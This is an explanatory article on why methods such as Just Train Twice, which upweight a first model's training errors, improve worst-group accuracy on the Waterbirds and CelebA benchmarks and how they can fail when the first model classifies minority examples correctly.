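# When an initial model's errors fail to identify the minority group

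## How a first model's errors are used to find a minority group

In machine learning, group robustness is the problem of training a classifier that works on every part of its data and not only on average. A rule that holds for most training examples can give high average accuracy but fail on the rest. For example, a network that classifies photographs of birds may rely on the background, since most seabirds in its training photographs have water behind them, and then mislabel a gull in front of a forest. Researchers can correct this problem fairly well if they have a record of which group each training example belongs to, but those records are expensive. Between 2019 and 2021, several teams proposed methods that need far fewer of them. These methods train a first model in the ordinary way, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and give those examples more weight when training a second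 model. They depend on the first model's errors being mostly the rare cases where the rule fails.

### Two standard datasets

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from two image datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photos, pasted them onto ocean, lake or forest backgrounds, and labelled each picture "waterbird" or "landbird". In the training set, they placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The background is a spurious attribute, a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A model that predicts the label from such an attribute has learned a shortcut.

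The second dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The same team set the task of telling blond hair from darker hair and treated gender as the spurious attribute, because very few of the blond people in the dataset are men.

A group is the set of all examples that share the same label and the same value of the spurious attribute, so each dataset has four groups. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, list how many training examples each one has:

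| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
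| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

An example is bias-aligned if the spurious attribute points to the right label and bias-conflicting if it points to the wrong one. A minority group is a small group of bias-conflicting examples. Waterbirds has two minority groups, which together contain 240 of its 4,795 pictures.

In CelebA, the only minority group is the 1,387 blond men. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, against 2% of the men, so a network can mostly exploit the fact that men are almost never blond. Non-blond women also fit the definition of bias-conflicting if being a woman counts as pointing to blond hair, but they are the largest group in the dataset.

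Waterbirds is easier to work with than most real data because Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation set (the data for choosing settings) and the test set. They did this to have enough examples of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. They warn that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set.

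### Average error and worst-group error

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss over all n training examples, where ℓ_i, the loss on example i, is a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the right label:

$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}$$

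Each example counts equally, so a group affects average accuracy in proportion to its size. A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures right (95.0%) and every minority picture wrong. Misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land lowers average accuracy by 1.2 points, and misclassifying every blond man in CelebA lowers it by 0.9 points.

To expose this, researchers report the error on whichever group does worst:

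$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x) \neq y] \;\big|\; g\,\big]$$

Here 𝒢 is the set of groups, f is the classifier, and the indicator **1** equals one for a wrong prediction and zero for a right one, so the expectation is the error rate within group g. Worst-group accuracy is one minus the largest of these error rates. The background-only classifier has an average accuracy of 95.0% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

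### Training with full group labels

If every training example carries a group label, there is a direct remedy. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which replaces the average over examples by the largest of the group averages:

$$J_{\text{DRO}}(\theta) = \max_{g} L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

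with n_g the number of training examples in group g. In practice the algorithm keeps one weight per group and raises the weight of groups whose loss is high, so the 56 waterbirds on land can matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

The group DRO objective is not enough on its own, because large networks can fit their training data perfectly. The loss is then near zero in every group, and group DRO has nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM networks to convergence with the usual settings and got 100.0% accuracy on the worst group's training examples in Waterbirds and 99.9% in CelebA, but only 60.0% and 41.1% on the worst group at test time. Group DRO did well only after they limited how closely the network fit the training data, either with a much stronger ℓ2 penalty on large weights or by stopping training early.

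Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which for CelebA means 162,770 faces. Text can take more work to label, because an annotator of online comments has to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Later work uses group DRO as the benchmark for what a method can achieve with full group labels.

### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed JTT, the best-known method that does not need group labels on the training set.

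1. Train an identification model with ERM on the whole training set, but only for a limited time T.
2. Run this model over the training set and collect every example it misclassifies. This is the error set E.
3. Build a new training set in which each example from E appears λ_up times and every other example once. The number λ_up is the upweight factor.
4. Train a final model with ERM on the new set.
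5. Repeat for other values of T, the upweight factor, the learning rate and the strength of the ℓ2 penalty, and keep the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set that does have group labels.

In symbols, with f_id for the identification model, the error set is

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) \;:\; f_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

and the final model minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i = \lambda_{\text{up}} \text{ if example } i \text{ is in } E, \text{ and } w_i = 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

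JTT with an upweight factor of 1 is ordinary ERM, so given a large enough validation set, the tuning in step 5 should never make JTT worse than ERM. The validation set needs group labels, because JTT loses its advantage if it is tuned on average accuracy.

The reweighting is strong, as an idealized case shows. Suppose the identification model misclassified exactly the 240 minority pictures in Waterbirds and nothing else. With the upweight factor of 100 that Liu and colleagues selected by search for this dataset, those pictures would count as 24,000 examples against 4,555 others, and waterbirds on land would go from 1.2% to 19.6% of the training weight. A factor of 19 would be enough to give the two sets about equal weight. Real error sets match the minority groups much less closely. For CelebA, the search selected a factor of 50.

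The error set stays fixed after step 2, which seems to matter. Liu and colleagues also tried updating it during the final training, using the final model's current errors. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with an update every 10 epochs (an epoch is one pass over the training data), 72.1% with one every 20, and 88.6% with one every 50. CVaR DRO, an older method that keeps shifting its weight to the examples with the highest current loss, reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA in the same comparison. Liu and colleagues left the reason as an open question.

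### The assumption underneath

JTT works only if the identification model's errors fall mainly on the minority group. Liu and colleagues rely on the empirical observation that an ERM model of sufficiently low complexity tends to fit the groups in which an easy spurious correlation holds, and not the groups that lack it. This may be because a network that cannot yet fit everything lowers its average loss most by fitting the largest groups. In Waterbirds, the groups whose background matches the bird type make up 95% of the training data, and the model can fit them using the background alone.

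This observation slightly predates JTT. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) reported that networks come to rely on a spurious correlation only when it is easier to learn than the intended feature, and that they rely on it most early in training. Its method trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that gives extra weight to examples it already gets right with confidence, which amplifies whatever easy rule it has learned. The second gives more weight to examples that are hard for the first. JTT drops the deliberate biasing and parallel training, and uses a plain ERM model whose training is stopped early.

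Sagawa and colleagues' measurements give the assumption some support, but only early in training. After one epoch, their ERM network correctly classified only 7.1% of the worst group's training examples on Waterbirds and 14.2% on CelebA. An error set taken then would contain about 93% of the worst group on Waterbirds and 86% on CelebA. The Waterbirds set would also contain more than 400 bias-aligned pictures, since the network was still wrong on 13.8% of the whole training set. At convergence, after 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, the same kind of network classified nearly every training example correctly, so the error set would be empty or close to it.

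So the assumption holds only during a window of training, and T has to fall inside it. The timing of that window depends on the other settings. Liu and colleagues used T = 1 epoch on CelebA but T = 60 on Waterbirds, where their learning rate was a hundred times smaller than in Sagawa and colleagues' one-epoch run and their ℓ2 penalty was ten thousand times the usual strength. On Waterbirds, the final model's worst-group accuracy was high for T between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range.

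### Results on the two datasets

Liu and colleagues report the following test accuracies. They chose the settings of all three methods by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | validation set | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| JTT | validation set | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
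| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

JTT closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds and 81% on CelebA. It also beats *Learning from Failure*, which reached 78.0% and 77.2%. However, JTT's average accuracy is lower than ERM's, by 4.0 points on Waterbirds and 7.6 on CelebA. On CelebA, group DRO loses only 2.7 points of average accuracy and has higher worst-group accuracy than JTT, so training without group labels does reduce accuracy there.

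The group DRO row comes from Sagawa and colleagues' earlier paper, while Liu and colleagues trained the other models themselves, so the results are not perfectly comparable. The comparison has still held up reasonably well. In a 2026 comparison that Jo and colleagues compiled largely from earlier papers, worst-group accuracy for ERM, JTT and group DRO was 62.6%, 83.8% and 90.6% on Waterbirds, and 47.7%, 81.5% and 89.3% on CelebA. The ERM figure for Waterbirds is ten points lower than in the 2021 table, which suggests that this baseline varies considerably with tuning. Yet JTT closes almost the same share of the gap between ERM and group DRO as it did in 2021, at 76% on Waterbirds and 81% on CelebA, so that share is probably a safer summary of the method than the gain in points.

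Last-layer retraining is an alternative that takes less compute, because it keeps the features of an ERM-trained network fixed and refits only the final classification layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, refit that layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group and reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. They attributed this to ERM having already learned the relevant features and only giving the spurious ones too much weight in the last layer. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced most of the gain to the better group balance of the held-out set. A variant that skips the balancing and instead gives more weight to held-out examples on which the first model does badly therefore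 depends on that model's errors, much as JTT does.

### How the assumption can fail

The identification model may already classify the minority correctly. This can happen because training ran long enough to fit every example, as Kumar (2026) describes in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, or because the spurious attribute is hard to learn. In the second case, according to *Complexity Matters* (2024), the model's learning of the shortcut may never separate clearly from its learning of the real feature. Hard or mislabelled majority examples may also crowd the error set. Mislabelled examples tend to have large losses, according to Jo and colleagues, so selecting examples by loss picks them up along with the bias-conflicting ones. The data may also contain several spurious attributes, so that suppressing one strengthens the model's reliance on another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context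 Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, reports this effect from work by Li and colleagues.

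## What the error set contains when the method works

JTT works well on Waterbirds and CelebA, even though most examples in its error sets for both datasets are bias-aligned.

### Precision, recall and enrichment

Suppose a group g makes up a share s_g of the n training examples, and the identification model misclassifies a fraction e_g of that group. Then n·s_g·e_g examples from g enter the error set. The precision of the error set for g is this number divided by the size of the whole set, which is the same product summed over all groups. The n cancels:

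$$\text{precision}_g = \frac{s_g\, e_g}{\sum_{h \in \mathcal{G}} s_h\, e_h}$$

The denominator is the identification model's error rate on the entire training set, ē. Recall for g, the share of the group that is in the error set, is simply e_g. Enrichment measures how much more common the group is in the error set than in the training data:

$$\text{enrichment}_g = \frac{\text{precision}_g}{s_g} = \frac{e_g}{\bar{e}}$$

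Precision depends on the size of the group, while recall does not, so a small group can have high recall and low precision. If a model misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land and 5% of the other pictures in Waterbirds, recall for waterbirds on land would be 100% but precision would be only 19%. For precision to exceed 50%, the model would have to misclassify fewer than 1.2% of the other pictures. A model weak enough to misclassify the whole minority group is unlikely to be that accurate on the other pictures.

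Liu and colleagues measured the error set's recall and precision for the worst group, which they define as the group with the lowest ERM test accuracy. On Waterbirds, recall was 87.5% and precision 19.1%. On CelebA, recall was 94.7% and precision 9.4%. Precision was lower on their two text datasets, MultiNLI (2.2%) and CivilComments (7.8%).

### The two error sets in counts

Liu and colleagues publish rates, but these can be converted to approximate counts. On Waterbirds, 87.5% of the 56 waterbirds on land is 49 pictures. If these are 19.1% of the error set, the whole set holds about 257. Multiplying each group's enrichment by its share of the training data gives its share of the error set. The last three columns of this table come from calculations like these, so they have some rounding error.

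| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Published enrichment | Number in error set | Share of error set | Share of group misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 19% | 87.5% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 6.97 | 68 | 26% | 37% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 53% | 13% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 2% | 0.1% |
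| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 10.44 | 1,310 | 9% | 95% |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 5.42 | 10,700 | 76% | 47% |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 0.32 | 1,800 | 13% | 3% |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 0.01 | 60 | 0.4% | 0.1% |

More than half of the Waterbirds error set is waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned. The two minority groups, which are bias-conflicting, together make up 46%. The CelebA error set has about 14,000 images, and three quarters of them are blond women, who outnumber the blond men eight to one.

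The last two CelebA rows may be swapped. A model that links men with dark hair should rarely misclassify non-blond men, and ERM's test accuracy is indeed higher on them than on non-blond women (99.3% against 95.1%). Yet the published enrichment is higher for non-blond men. If the rows are swapped, the error set would contain about 2,000 non-blond women and very few non-blond men. The counts for blond people would not change.

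### Why the bias-aligned members help

Most of the bias-aligned examples in the error set come from the rarer class. Waterbirds are 23% of the Waterbirds training set but 72% of its error set, and blond people are 15% of the CelebA training set but 86% of its error set. Liu and colleagues suggest that label imbalance causes this. Early in training, a model can also easily lower its average loss by favoring the common label, and it then makes its mistakes on examples with the rare label.

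The Waterbirds error rates fit this account. The model misclassifies 87.5% of pictures of waterbirds on land, where both the background and the prevalence of landbirds favour the wrong answer. The two influences oppose each other for landbirds on water, where the error rate is 37%, and for waterbirds on water, where it is 13%. Both favour the right answer for landbirds on land, and the model is almost never wrong on those pictures.

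Upweighting the error set therefore changes both how common each label is and how strongly the background correlates with the label. The next table shows the effect on Waterbirds with JTT's upweight factor of 100. The last column keeps the same factor but removes the waterbirds on water from the error set. All figures are calculated from the counts above.

| Share of training weight | ERM | JTT's error set | Error set without waterbirds on water |
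|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 16.2% | 29.3% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 22.9% | 41.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 48.0% | 6.3% |
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 12.9% | 23.2% |
| All waterbirds | 23.2% | 64.2% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds among pictures with water behind the bird | 85% | 68% | 13% |
| Waterbirds among pictures with land behind the bird | 1.6% | 56% | 56% |

Under ERM, the background strongly predicts the type of bird, because 85% of pictures with water show a waterbird, against 1.6% of pictures with land. With JTT's weights, the figures are 68% and 56%, so the background predicts very little. The waterbirds on water are necessary for this because they offset the 68 landbirds on water, which would otherwise dominate the pictures with water once each counted a hundred times.

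The same calculation for CelebA, with an upweight factor of 50, shows a less complete correction. Blond people go from 15% to about 72% of the training weight, and blond men from 0.9% to about 8%. But men go only from 6% to 11% of the blond weight, whereas waterbirds on land go from 5% to 25% of the waterbird weight. JTT's gain on CelebA probably comes more from making blond hair common in training than from making men common among blond people. This would also fit the 7.6-point loss in average accuracy, since a model that classifies too many people as blond makes its extra mistakes on the non-blond majority.

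If this reading is right, a cleaner error set should help on CelebA and make little difference on Waterbirds. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) comes close to testing this. Its method, GIC, trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute by looking for a feature that predicts the label well in the training data but whose relation to the label changes in a second dataset with a different mix of groups. Han and Zou then used the inferred groups in several second-stage methods, including JTT's upweighting. With upweighting, replacing the ERM model's errors with GIC's groups raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 81.5% to between 87.2% and 87.8%, depending on whether the second dataset had class labels. On Waterbirds it went from 83.8% to between 82.1% and 84.1%, which is no clear gain.

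Han and Zou also found that GIC tended to put short-haired blond women in the inferred group of blond men. They warn that such mistakes can put too many majority examples in the inferred minority and make group imbalance worse under resampling. They argue that the same mistakes help Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, because a blend with a short-haired woman looks more like a blond man than a blend with a long-haired man does.

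### Changing the contents of the error set

Liu and colleagues ran two ablations on Waterbirds to test how much the error set's composition matters. An ablation changes one part of a method to measure its effect.

| Error set | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.7% |
| All waterbirds on water removed | 80.7% |
| Each member swapped for a random example from its own group | 86.0% |

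Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set raises its precision for the worst group from 19% to about 40% and leaves recall unchanged, but worst-group accuracy falls by six points. Liu and colleagues attribute the importance of these pictures to label imbalance. The weights suggest a further reason. After the removal, waterbirds carry only 13% of the weight among pictures with water, against 56% among pictures with land. Background and label are again correlated, but in the opposite direction, so a network could learn that water means landbird.

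The swap has almost no effect, so the number of examples from each group matters much more than which examples they are. This is a little surprising, since one might expect the pictures the first model got wrong to be especially informative.

In further experiments, Liu and colleagues replaced the bias-aligned members with random bias-aligned examples, without keeping the two bias-aligned groups in proportion, and worst-group accuracy fell significantly. This still agrees with the swap, because the mix of groups changed. About 77% of the bias-aligned pictures in Waterbirds are landbirds on land, so a random draw replaces mostly waterbirds with mostly landbirds. Replacing the bias-conflicting members with random bias-conflicting ones lowered accuracy only slightly.

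They also removed either all the bias-aligned or all the bias-conflicting members of the error set, on both datasets, and each removal significantly lowered worst-group accuracy. Part of that drop may come from reusing the settings, including the upweight factor, tuned for the full error set. The same may be true of the six-point drop.

A final comparison used the true group labels to upweight only the bias-conflicting examples. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, better than ERM but well below JTT. The CelebA result is weak evidence about error sets because 98% of the bias-conflicting examples there are non-blond women, who need no upweighting. The Waterbirds result is more useful because both bias-conflicting groups are true minorities. Even an upweighting factor of 19, which would make the background uninformative, would leave waterbirds with only 23% of the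 training weight. Liu and colleagues point out that someone with group labels can do much better by weighting each of the four groups separately.

### How much class balance achieves alone

If much of the benefit comes from the rarer class, balancing the classes should capture a good part of it without an identification model or an error set. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared class balancing with the error-set approach on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each five times and chose the best by worst-group validation accuracy.

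Class balancing, which samples every class equally often, had an average worst-group accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 74.1% for JTT and 73.5% for ERM. It scored 82.9% on CelebA and 86.1% on Waterbirds, while JTT scored 75.6% and 85.6%. The differences among the three methods were not statistically significant, and JTT's CelebA result had a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, reran JTT from its published code with three random seeds and got 86.8% on Waterbirds and 78.7% on CelebA. These results are fairly good evidence that class balancing comes close to JTT, but only weak evidence that it beats JTT.

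Class balancing can also cause problems, depending on which class contains the minority group. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that when they balanced CelebA by drawing blond faces more often, worst-group accuracy collapsed over a long training run. They think the network overfit to the blond men because it trained on the same images of them repeatedly. Discarding non-blond faces until the classes were equal in size worked better, because it kept all 1,387 blond men and raised their share of the data from 0.9% to about 2.9%.

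On Waterbirds, discarding data hurt. The larger class, landbirds, includes a minority group of 184 pictures of landbirds on water, and cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of those pictures. The background also stays as informative as before, because 95% of each class is still on its usual background.

Last-layer retraining shows the effects and limits of class balance more clearly because the features stay fixed. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, refit the last layer on held-out data with balanced classes but no group labels. Averaged over the same four datasets, this reached 94% of the worst-group accuracy of retraining with balanced groups, compared with 76% without class balancing.

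The average combines very different results on the two image datasets. On Waterbirds, class balancing did about as well as group balancing (92.6% against 92.4%), but each class in the held-out images is already split evenly between backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CelebA, where the held-out data is as skewed as the training data, class balancing reached 73.7% and group balancing 87.0%.

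The same paper closed most of that gap by finetuning the last layer on held-out examples where an ERM model and an early-stopped copy of it disagreed, which gave 83.9% on CelebA. Part of what an error set corrects is therefore class imbalance, but selecting examples by a model's behaviour can help further when the minority is a small part of the rarer class.

### Two error sets with the same precision

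Kumar goes further and argues that recall matters more than precision, because giving extra weight to a majority example does little harm. The evidence is a single run on Waterbirds. The method blurs each training image and flags it if a fully trained model changes its prediction. It flagged 462 images, 169 of them from the two minority groups (36.6% precision and 70.4% recall). Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels.

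The majority pictures in Kumar's set were very different from those in JTT's. The published rates imply that about 255 of the 293 were landbirds on land, the most common group. These probably did little harm because Kumar's method splits each class into flagged and unflagged pictures and gives the four resulting sets equal weight, which keeps the two classes balanced no matter how many landbirds it flags by mistake.

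JTT lacks this protection because it gives every example in the error set the same extra weight. Suppose its Waterbirds error set held the same 49 waterbirds on land, but the other 208 examples were all landbirds on land. Precision and recall for the worst group would still be 19.1% and 87.5%. But after upweighting by 100, landbirds on land would carry 80% of the training weight and waterbirds 20%. Waterbirds would make up 17% of the weight among images with land backgrounds and 85% among those with water backgrounds, so the background would still strongly predict the label.

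The method can therefore work even when minority examples make up a small share of the error set. The outcome depends on which other examples are in the set, and on whether giving them more weight weakens or preserves the link between the spurious attribute and the label.

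## Minority examples that the first model already gets right

The error set's recall for a group falls as the identification model learns to classify that group correctly. On Waterbirds, JTT's identification model got seven of the 56 waterbirds on land right. If it had got 50 right, only six would have received extra weight.

A model may get minority examples right because it has memorized them. It then often still relies on the shortcut and fails on new examples from the same group, but the error set no longer reveals this. A model may also get them right because it has started to learn the core feature, the one that determines the label. Little may then need correcting, or the model may be right by such a narrow margin that it still fails on many test examples.

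### Training the identification model for too long

On Waterbirds, JTT works well only if the identification model trains for between 40 and 60 epochs. Liu and colleagues tested 20 to 100 epochs and attribute the lower worst-group accuracy below 40 and above 60 to less informative error sets.

The cause probably differs at each end of the range. After too few epochs, the model still misclassifies many bias-aligned pictures, which dilute the error set. Recall falls after too many epochs because the model has fitted the minority pictures. This is an inference, since the sweep recorded final accuracy and not recall. It fits the measurements by Sagawa and colleagues, whose ERM network misclassified almost all of the worst group's training pictures after one epoch and none at convergence.

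When tuning JTT, Liu and colleagues tried only 40, 50 and 60 epochs for T on Waterbirds, and one and two epochs on the other three datasets.

Recall was lowest on MultiNLI, where the error set after two epochs held only 67.1% of the worst group. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is the presence of words such as "no" and "never". JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6%, against 77.7% for group DRO. It closed 48% of the gap to group DRO, the smallest share among the four datasets. Low recall is one possible reason, but precision was also very low.

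A method can also stop identifying the minority group partway through training. In its best setting for Waterbirds, CVaR DRO upweights the fifth of the training set with the highest current loss. At times, that fifth contained as little as 20% of the waterbirds on land, which is what a random fifth would contain. The network probably learns the upweighted images, so their loss falls and they drop out of the set.

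### How strong the spurious attribute has to be

Even an early model can classify the minority correctly if the spurious attribute does not dominate its predictions. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, worked out when this happens in a simple case. They analyse a two-layer network that learns two classes by gradient descent on a squared loss. Each input is the sum of a core feature that belongs to its class, a spurious feature, and random noise. In the first training steps, such a network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature makes its own contribution to the output:

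$$\text{core} \approx k\,t\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad \text{spurious} \approx k\,t\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Positive values push the output toward the correct class c, and negative values toward the other class c′. The number of training steps is t, and k is a constant shared by both features. The squared lengths ‖v_c‖² and ‖v_s‖² measure how strong the features are. Of the n training examples, n_c are in class c, n_{c,s} are in class c and carry the spurious feature s, and n_{c′,s} are in class c′ and carry s. The core feature's contribution therefore grows with the size of its class, while the spurious feature's contribution grows only with the difference between its counts in the two classes.

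In a dataset with two classes of 1,000 examples each, 950 examples in each class carry the spurious feature that usually goes with that class, and 50 carry the other class's spurious feature. If the core and spurious features are equally strong, the core contribution is 1,000/2,000 = 0.50 for every example. The spurious contribution is (950 − 50)/2,000 = 0.45 for a majority example and −0.45 for a minority example. The table shows the sum of the two contributions, ignoring noise, first for equal strengths and then with the squared strength of the spurious feature doubled.

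| Squared strength of the spurious feature | Group | Core | Spurious | Output toward the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the core feature | majority | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Same as the core feature | minority | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Twice the core feature | majority | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Twice the core feature | minority | 0.50 | −0.90 | −0.40 |

When the two features are equally strong, the network classifies every minority example correctly and the error set is empty. The outputs of the two groups are still far apart, at 0.95 and 0.05, so they could be used to find the minority, but counting errors does not use this difference. When the spurious feature is stronger, all 100 minority examples are in the error set.

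By the same arithmetic, when the two classes are of equal size, the network misclassifies the minority only if r(2ρ − 1) > 1, where ρ is the share of examples whose spurious feature matches their class and r is the squared strength of the spurious feature divided by that of the core feature. This means r must exceed 1.11 when ρ = 0.95, 2 when ρ = 0.75, and 5 when ρ = 0.6. The weaker the correlation, the stronger the spurious feature must be, relative to the core feature, for the network to misclassify the minority.

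With noise, the first model misclassifies some of the minority examples, so the failure is only partial. Suppose that in the equal-strength case, noise spreads each group's outputs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outputs for about 31% of the minority examples, or roughly 15 of the 50 in each class, then fall below zero. The error set contains only minority examples but misses most of them. If it held all 50, an upweight factor of 19 would give the two spurious features equal weight within a class. With only 15, the factor has to be 61, which puts most of the extra weight on very few examples. Yang and colleagues argue that such heavy weights also magnify any milder spurious correlation within the small set.

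Class sizes also affect which minority examples the first model gets right. With the Waterbirds counts and equally strong features, the formulas give 0.23 − 0.72 = −0.49 for waterbirds on land and 0.77 − 0.18 = 0.59 for landbirds on water. This ignores a further term that favours the more common class. The model would therefore misclassify the waterbirds on land but correctly classify the landbirds on water, although both are minority groups. It would misclassify the landbirds on water only if the squared strength of the background were more than four times that of the bird. JTT's real error set also contains a much larger share of the waterbirds on land than of the landbirds on water. The agreement is only rough, because real networks are far from the theorem's assumptions.

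A second theorem covers the end of the nearly linear phase and compares the two features' noise-to-signal ratios (the noise along each feature divided by the feature's length). If the classes are balanced, the minority is small, and the spurious feature's ratio is well below the core feature's, the output for majority examples depends almost entirely on the spurious feature. JTT relies on this situation, which requires the spurious attribute to be the cleaner signal.

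### Clustering early outputs instead of counting errors

The groups can be separable even when the model classifies both correctly, so Yang and colleagues propose SPARE, a method that looks for clusters in the model's outputs early in training.

1. Train a network with ERM for an epoch or two.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's output. A standard measure of how well separated the clusters are sets their number.
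3. Train the final model, drawing each example with a probability that is inversely related to the size of its cluster.

In the worked example, SPARE would put the outputs near 0.95 in one cluster and those near 0.05 in another, then sample both clusters equally often. When the clusters are less distinct, it samples more heavily from the small ones. SPARE never enlarges the training set, so it takes 1 hour 16 minutes on Waterbirds, compared with 9 hours 5 minutes for JTT.

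SPARE still needs group labels on the benchmarks. Yang and colleagues chose the clustering epoch by how well the clusters recovered the groups in a labelled validation set, although they searched only the first epoch or two. On CelebA they clustered the last layer's input features because this worked better than clustering the outputs, which the theorem is about.

They tested group inference most directly on Restricted ImageNet, a set of nine broad classes of photographs. After inspecting SPARE's clusters, they found that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects. They then labelled the insect and frog backgrounds by hand to measure recall. The table also includes GEORGE, an older method that clusters the features of a fully trained network.

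| Method | Minority recall | Insect minority accuracy | Frog minority accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 91.7% | 80.8% | 96.0% |
| JTT | 82.6% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| GEORGE | 85.4% | 89.4% | 80.8% | 94.8% |
| SPARE | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.3% | 95.4% |

SPARE missed 7% of the minority examples and JTT missed 17%, a difference too small to explain why JTT lost 17 points on the insect minority. Yang and colleagues suggest that upweighting misclassified examples does harm here because many of them are outliers or are mislabeled. The accuracy figures are also uncertain. The frog figures are all multiples of 1/26, so that group may have as few as 26 test pictures, in which case the gain over ERM would be three pictures.

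On CelebA, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each method's inferred groups were associated with the labelled attributes. SPARE's groups mostly followed gender, while JTT's mostly followed hair colour. Consistent with this, three quarters of JTT's CelebA error set are blond women. SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.3% on CelebA and 91.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 81.5% and 83.1% for JTT. It also beat JTT on a dataset with two spurious attributes.

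Better groups account for only part of this gain. When Yang and colleagues applied JTT's upsampling to SPARE's groups on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.2%, 3.1 points above JTT. (Their text gives the gain as 4.5 points, which does not match their tables.) Both results vary by more than three points between runs, so the difference could be noise. Replacing the upsampling with SPARE's own sampling added 5.4 points. Clustering seems to find more of the minority than using the first model's errors does, but on Waterbirds, how a method weights the groups afterwards probably matters at least as much.

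### Choosing examples for last-layer retraining

Last-layer retraining is another way to get around memorization, because it can use errors on data that the network has not trained on. The training errors of Sagawa and colleagues' converged Waterbirds network would not have helped identify the worst group, but its errors on held-out pictures would have included about 40% of that group.

SELF (selective last-layer finetuning), the method of LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, uses held-out data in this way. One version looks for disagreement between an ERM model and an early-stopped copy of it. A simpler version collects the examples that the ERM model misclassifies, balances the classes, and finetunes the last layer on them. A third version looks for disagreement between the ERM model and a copy made with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

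Selecting examples on which the final model and an early copy of it disagree can find minority examples that the final model gets right. For example, the final model may correctly classify a waterbird on land that the early copy, which relied more on the background, classified as a landbird. Selecting only the final model's errors would miss this picture. When both models misclassify a picture, they agree, so only selection by error would include it. Disagreement should therefore help most when the final model has learned much of the minority group but the early copy had not.

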